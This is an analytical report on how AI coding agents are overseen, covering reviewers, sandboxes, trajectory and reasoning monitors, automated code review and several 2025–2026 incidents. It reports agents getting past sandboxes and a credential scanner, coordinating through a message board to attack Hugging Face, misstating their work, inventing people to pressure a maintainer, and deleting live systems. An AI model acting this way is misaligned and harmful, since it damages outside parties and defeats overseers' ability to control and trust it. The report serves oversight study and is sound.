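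Using a model to grade sessions could bias the results towards auto mode. If the grading model and auto mode's reviewer miss the same kinds of harm, the reviewer will let that harm through and the grader will score the session as clean. People approving commands miss different kinds of harm, so the grader would probably detect more of what they let through. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions or the grader's accuracy.

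The result agrees with the study of paid testers, in which people also did worse than auto mode. It adds some evidence that the gap exists in real work, but is a poor estimate of the gap's size.

A figure from Gusto is even harder to interpret. The company reports that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included at least one refusal by auto mode. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless tool calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

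In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, not just Claude Code. The data here come from programmers, who can usually test an agent's work and restore an earlier version. These findings may not apply to people who use an agent to handle their email.

### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how OpenAI's Auto-review reduces interruptions by following 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company.

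| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The sandbox reduced the number of actions that needed any decision from 10,000 to 720, and the reviewer then reduced the number that needed a person from 720 to three. At 30 seconds each, a person would have spent six hours on all 720 requests to leave the sandbox, compared with a minute and a half on those three.

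OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and says the proportions depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox's settings. An agent that often needs the network, for example, would send many more requests to the reviewer.

The snapshot counts interruptions but doesn't measure harm. Its counts would be the same if all seven refusals were false alarms and several of the 713 approvals were mistakes. It also doesn't show whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed actions caused harm.

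### Monitoring agents inside OpenAI

Auto-review examines only an agent's requests to leave the sandbox, whereas a trajectory monitor follows everything the agent does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such monitoring for all internal work in which Astra, the company's most capable released model, uses tools. The monitor checks for signs of misalignment and alerts staff, who can stop the work. A system that OpenAI described in July can also pause a session by itself. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now runs a similar monitor whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power.

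A monitor with complete coverage examines every action, but it may still fail to recognise a harmful one, or staff may respond after the agent has finished.

OpenAI also compared two models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 real internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Using real tasks should make the test more realistic than using invented ones, but the number of flags depends on what the monitor can detect as well as on what the model does.

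OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. This monitoring has become less dependable with Astra, which OpenAI found was better able than GPT-5.6 Sol to control its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

If the flags in the simulation relied partly on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning rather than behaving better. OpenAI cautioned in a later revision of the system card that a model with no observed failures is not necessarily reliable in every setting.

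### Automated review of finished code

Programmers usually submit a finished change as a pull request, so colleagues can review it before merging it into the shared code. Because the change affects nobody until then, a reviewer can spend longer on it than on a command an agent is waiting to run.

At OpenAI, a model reviews every pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that can read the whole project and run its code. Earlier reviewers mostly had access to only the changed lines and a little surrounding code. With wider access, a GPT-5 model found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. By October 2025, the system was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

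The researchers deliberately let it miss some problems so that more of its comments would be worth reading, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. They wanted comments to maximise this value:

chance it is correct × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves $50, checking each comment takes $5 of a person's time, and a false alarm costs another $10 in lost patience. A comment that is 80% likely to be correct is worth $33 on average, while one that is 10% likely loses $9. With these invented figures, the reviewer should comment only when it is at least 25% sure.

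The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. A change shows that somebody took the comment seriously, but it doesn't prove that the comment was right.

The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code, so the reviewer might be too lenient towards its own work. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that it remained about as effective. That is only partly reassuring, because the rates measure how useful its comments were, not how much it missed. If the model overlooks a bug both when writing the code and when reviewing it, the bug produces no comment, so it affects neither rate.

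Another of their tests had a more worrying result. When they limited how much computation the reviewer could use, the number of known bugs it found fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that people overlook.

The researchers also warned that teams might come to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee.

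### When people stop reading the code

A study of one company shows how quickly automated review can take over. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

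By April 2026, each active developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
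|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody except the author reviewed grew much faster. If the shares and the growth in volume start from the same point, then for every 39 pull requests that people once commented on, they later commented on about 65, and for every 11 that once went unreviewed, about 99 later did.

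The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This resembles approval fatigue, but reviewers may also have read those changes carefully and found nothing wrong. Human review also declined partly because, late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

He and colleagues looked for signs that the code had become worse and found none. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

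These measures would probably reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but not a slow decline. Programmers revert a change when it soon causes a visible failure, but a security flaw might go unnoticed for a year, and they may never revert code that is just hard to maintain. The company also decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored, and its developers may have given the safer work to AI.

When people did review AI-authored code, they seem to have given it at least as much attention as other code. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled AI-authored received about 9% more human comments after the target was set and took about 20% longer from the first human review to a decision. The delay supports the researchers' view that human attention had become the bottleneck. They advise companies to set targets for how much code people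 review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and track the code that people no longer read.

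## What incident reports show

An incident report starts from a disastrous action and explains which limit should have stopped it and who eventually noticed. A single action like that would hardly affect measures such as the share of reverted code. The six cases below happened between December 2025 and July 2026.

| Case | Bound that failed | What noticed it | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
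| Long-running model inside OpenAI | Sandbox, and checks on single actions | Monitoring of limited internal use | Not published | Pause in use, new tests, trajectory monitor |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Network isolation of agents under test | Hugging Face; later, an OpenAI alert about other activity | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack nine days after it began | End of the test, tighter network limits, wider monitoring |
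| UK AI Security Institute tests | No enforced limit on use of the internet | Alert about data leaving a test system | About three days to the alert, then an hour to contain | Network limits, live monitoring of tests |
| Australian Medicare portal | The portal's access restrictions | OpenAI's later review of old runs | 54 days to find, 29 more to report | Government taskforce and review |
| AWS outage involving Kiro | An engineer's access, broader than intended | Not published | 13-hour interruption | Peer review for access to live systems |
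| PocketOS database | A credential with more power than its purpose required | PocketOS itself | The deletion took nine seconds | Delay before deletions take effect |

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI disclosed on 20 July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was allowing only limited, monitored use of it. When a sandbox blocked the model, it often looked for a way around the block instead of stopping and returning to the user as earlier models had. OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behavior.

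In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for submissions on the public site GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the result.

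OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak did little harm, but if the submission had contained a trade secret, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

In the second example, a model trying to solve a problem noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them from the system that evaluated submissions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential. The model then took a series of steps to get the credential past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the outcome. The model's messages to the user and its written reasoning openly stated that it was trying to get around the scanner.

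This is a form of the composition problem, except that the agent combined the steps in response to a refusal. If a check evaluates each step separately, a persistent agent can learn which steps will pass. OpenAI concluded that it also had to assess what outcome a sequence of actions was working towards, and it paused the model's internal use while it rebuilt the safeguards.

### Watching the whole session

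Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and trained it to remember instructions for longer. Its models had become worse at this as sessions went on, so a model could forget an instruction such as "only on Slack" and use GitHub.

The other change was a trajectory monitor, which checks the session as it runs for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or doing something the user ruled out. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

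Suppose the policy engine refuses a $270 refund that the shop's refund agent tries to issue, and the agent then issues the same customer three $90 refunds, which the shop's rules allow. A reviewer that sees only the third refund has little reason to object, but a monitor that reads the whole session also sees the earlier refusal.

By then the shop has paid at least some of the money. A trajectory monitor usually needs several steps to recognise a pattern, so it works best when the harmful step comes late. The model in the coding contest spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, which would have left time to pause it before anything became public.

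The pause also leaves the decision to a person who wants the job finished. If most alarms are false, users may continue every paused session, just as they approve most prompts. But they can review the sequence, which is closer to a plan than to a single command, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands.

### What the replay test measured

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by reconstructing a small set of internal work environments where the model had previously misbehaved and running the model in them again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It did not publish the number of environments, the catch rate or the false-alarm rate.

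A small test can rule out only a high miss rate. If 20 independent runs had each included a serious action and the safeguards had caught all 20, the true miss rate for such actions could still be as high as 14%. The environments also came from failures that OpenAI already knew about and had used to design the safeguards. Apollo's unseen attacks on auto mode were a harder test in this respect.

OpenAI adds that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action again, partly because its behaviour is random and partly because the reconstructions were imperfect. A replay without a serious incident could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model happened not to try anything serious.

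The severity ratings are open to argument too. OpenAI describes three of the misses:

- The model started a second agent with its permission checks off, although the task did not require this.
- It explored other running machines without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.
- It issued a command to stop every program it had the right to stop on one machine, but the command timed out before it could run.

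The last attempt did no damage only because it failed. An operator who judges attempts by their results will underestimate the risk from an agent that has been lucky.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative and was tuning them to interrupt people less. It had not published how the tuning affected the catch rate.

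### The attack on Hugging Face

The good record covered only that monitored use. On the day it published the record, OpenAI found evidence that agents in its security tests had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a test of how well models could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI turned some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access, but all the agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. They used this service to leave each other messages and, from 8 July, to get out of their sandboxes.

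METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. The agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these tests.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent, but did not know who was responsible.

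The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

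The victim therefore noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only after agents set off an alarm by doing something else.

### Three earlier warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs of trouble. The dates suggest that failing to act was the bigger problem, because OpenAI's staff or software noticed something at least three times.

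In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the test and found agents using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had brought down the package service, responders found that somebody had taken control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses.

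The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the people leading the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired a damaged service without realising that agents had been cooperating through it.

The alarm on 19 July went off at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

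In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which before the attack had concentrated on internal coding work, not on research runs like these. It now aims to cover all work in which a model has tools. The company removed the test, restricted network access and locked away the research model most responsible for the attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened these protections.

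OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both claims have the same weakness as the replay test, because OpenAI made them after it knew what had happened. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

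### Why the agents attacked

The first section left open whether this attack belonged under Anthropic's fourth cause of harm, an agent that pursues a goal of its own. In each task, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

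The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the codes. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not make this check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. This behaviour, which OpenAI calls misaligned, is closer to the fourth cause than to ordinary overeagerness, because a falsified score would have been useless to OpenAI. But the goal came from the task and from training that had sometimes rewarded cheating, so the attack is weak evidence that agents form goals unrelated to their work. Prompt injection, the third cause, also played a part, since agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents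 passed to them.

Agents also tried to falsify the record. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agent misstated some of what it had done, though METR found only small-scale falsification. This is a practical reason to keep the audit log out of the agent's reach.

METR's investigation is independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but not about OpenAI's response. OpenAI set the period METR could examine, which ended on 13 July, and OpenAI's detection of the attack was out of scope. The times of its internal alarms therefore come from its own account. Three investigators spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and warned that the agents were often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

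### An hour, or 84 days

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, contained an incident in its own tests within an hour. An Australian government agency learned of an intrusion by an OpenAI agent 84 days after it happened. The two figures measure different intervals, the first from alarm to containment and the second from intrusion to notification.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

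On the morning of 28 July, general network security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. No system monitored the agents' actions as they happened.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so none of them had to escape from anything. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. AISI is now adding detailed network limits, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

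In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public medical spending during an internal evaluation. The agent got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the intrusion to 18 June and counts 84 days until OpenAI reported it on 10 September. However, it uses the American date for the intrusion and the Australian date for the report. The agent got in early on 19 June Australian time, so the delay was 83 days.

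Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from government emails and messages released on 23 November. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old runs. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to report it. It attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

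The warning then went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public at 2:42 in the morning. The agency's security staff read it almost 36 hours later during a daily check, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after it arrived. The government has set up a taskforce to investigate the incident, including whether anyone broke the law.

The intrusions are most fairly compared by how long each went unnoticed, which was about three days at AISI and up to 54 days at OpenAI. Both are long when an agent can do serious damage in minutes. The portal's own defences had also failed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

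### When ordinary permissions fail

In two other incidents, the agent needed no unusual skill because someone had given it more authority than the job required, or had left that authority within its reach.

In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services tool that shows customers their cloud costs went down in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave an engineer broader access than intended, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

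Both accounts can be true, because the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the outage whatever the agent chose. But an engineer with the same access might have hesitated before deleting a live environment, so access that has been safe with people may not be safe with an agent. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which puts a second person back into the process.

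PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem while working on a test system. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the company's data.

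The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored with the database. No one could have stepped in that quickly, and a one-hour response target would not have helped. A token limited to domains would have prevented the loss, and backups the token couldn't access would have limited it.

Railway, the company that hosted the data, later recovered it and changed the deletion command to take effect only after a delay. The delay gives monitors and people time to detect a mistaken deletion while it can still be reversed, though it doesn't make an agent any less likely to delete the wrong volume.

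### Three actions that auto mode stopped

Incident reports mostly describe checks that failed. Anthropic has also described three actions that its staff's agents attempted and auto mode blocked.

In the first, an agent's upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, an agent tried to stop programs across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its work. It had also prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of specialised AI chips. In the third, somebody asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Each time, the agent either found a safer method or asked the user.

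A reviewer that knows the user's request can help in incidents like the first and third. Publishing a report or granting an administrator role may be legitimate, so the reviewer can only spot the problem by comparing the action with the request. The second incident needed less judgement, and a fixed limit on how many programs an agent may stop at once could also have caught it.

These examples show that auto mode can stop serious mistakes in real work, but not how often it does. Anthropic chose them and published no matching list of harmful actions that auto mode allowed. At the 83% catch rate Anthropic measured in March, auto mode would miss about 20 harmful actions for every 100 it stopped.

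The second example also shows how much severity ratings depend on scale and on who assigns them. Anthropic presents an attempt to stop programs on two thousand pods as a disaster averted, while OpenAI rated an attempt to stop every permitted program on one pod as minor.

### Incidents without a denominator

METR has collected 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or falsified their results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR would need to know how many runs the incidents came from to calculate a rate, which would be about one incident per 23,000 runs if there were a million runs and one per 23 million if there were a billion.

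The count also leaves out harm that nobody has noticed. Any list made in July would have omitted the Medicare intrusion, which had happened weeks earlier. Less obvious failures are the most likely to stay uncounted. PocketOS was bound to notice the loss of its database, but a shop could go for years without discovering that its agent had refunded the wrong customers.

Two independent sources can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a company's monitor finds 40 incidents and outsiders report ten, five of which the monitor had also found. The monitor caught half of the incidents that outsiders reported, so its 40 might be half of all incidents, for a total of about 80. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to overlook the same incidents, which seems likely for incidents with little visible effect.

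A rise in reported incidents is hard to interpret because it may reflect more searching rather than worse behaviour. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching old runs for misbehaviour. A company that searches harder can report more incidents than a careless competitor, even if its agents behave better.

METR wants developers to track incidents systematically. It also wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved. These investigations would better explain individual failures. Measuring how often incidents occur also requires someone to search every run, including those that triggered no alert.

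AISI did this for its 122 runs, using automated scans followed by expert review. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) included unauthorised actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates apply only to a hard hacking task with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.
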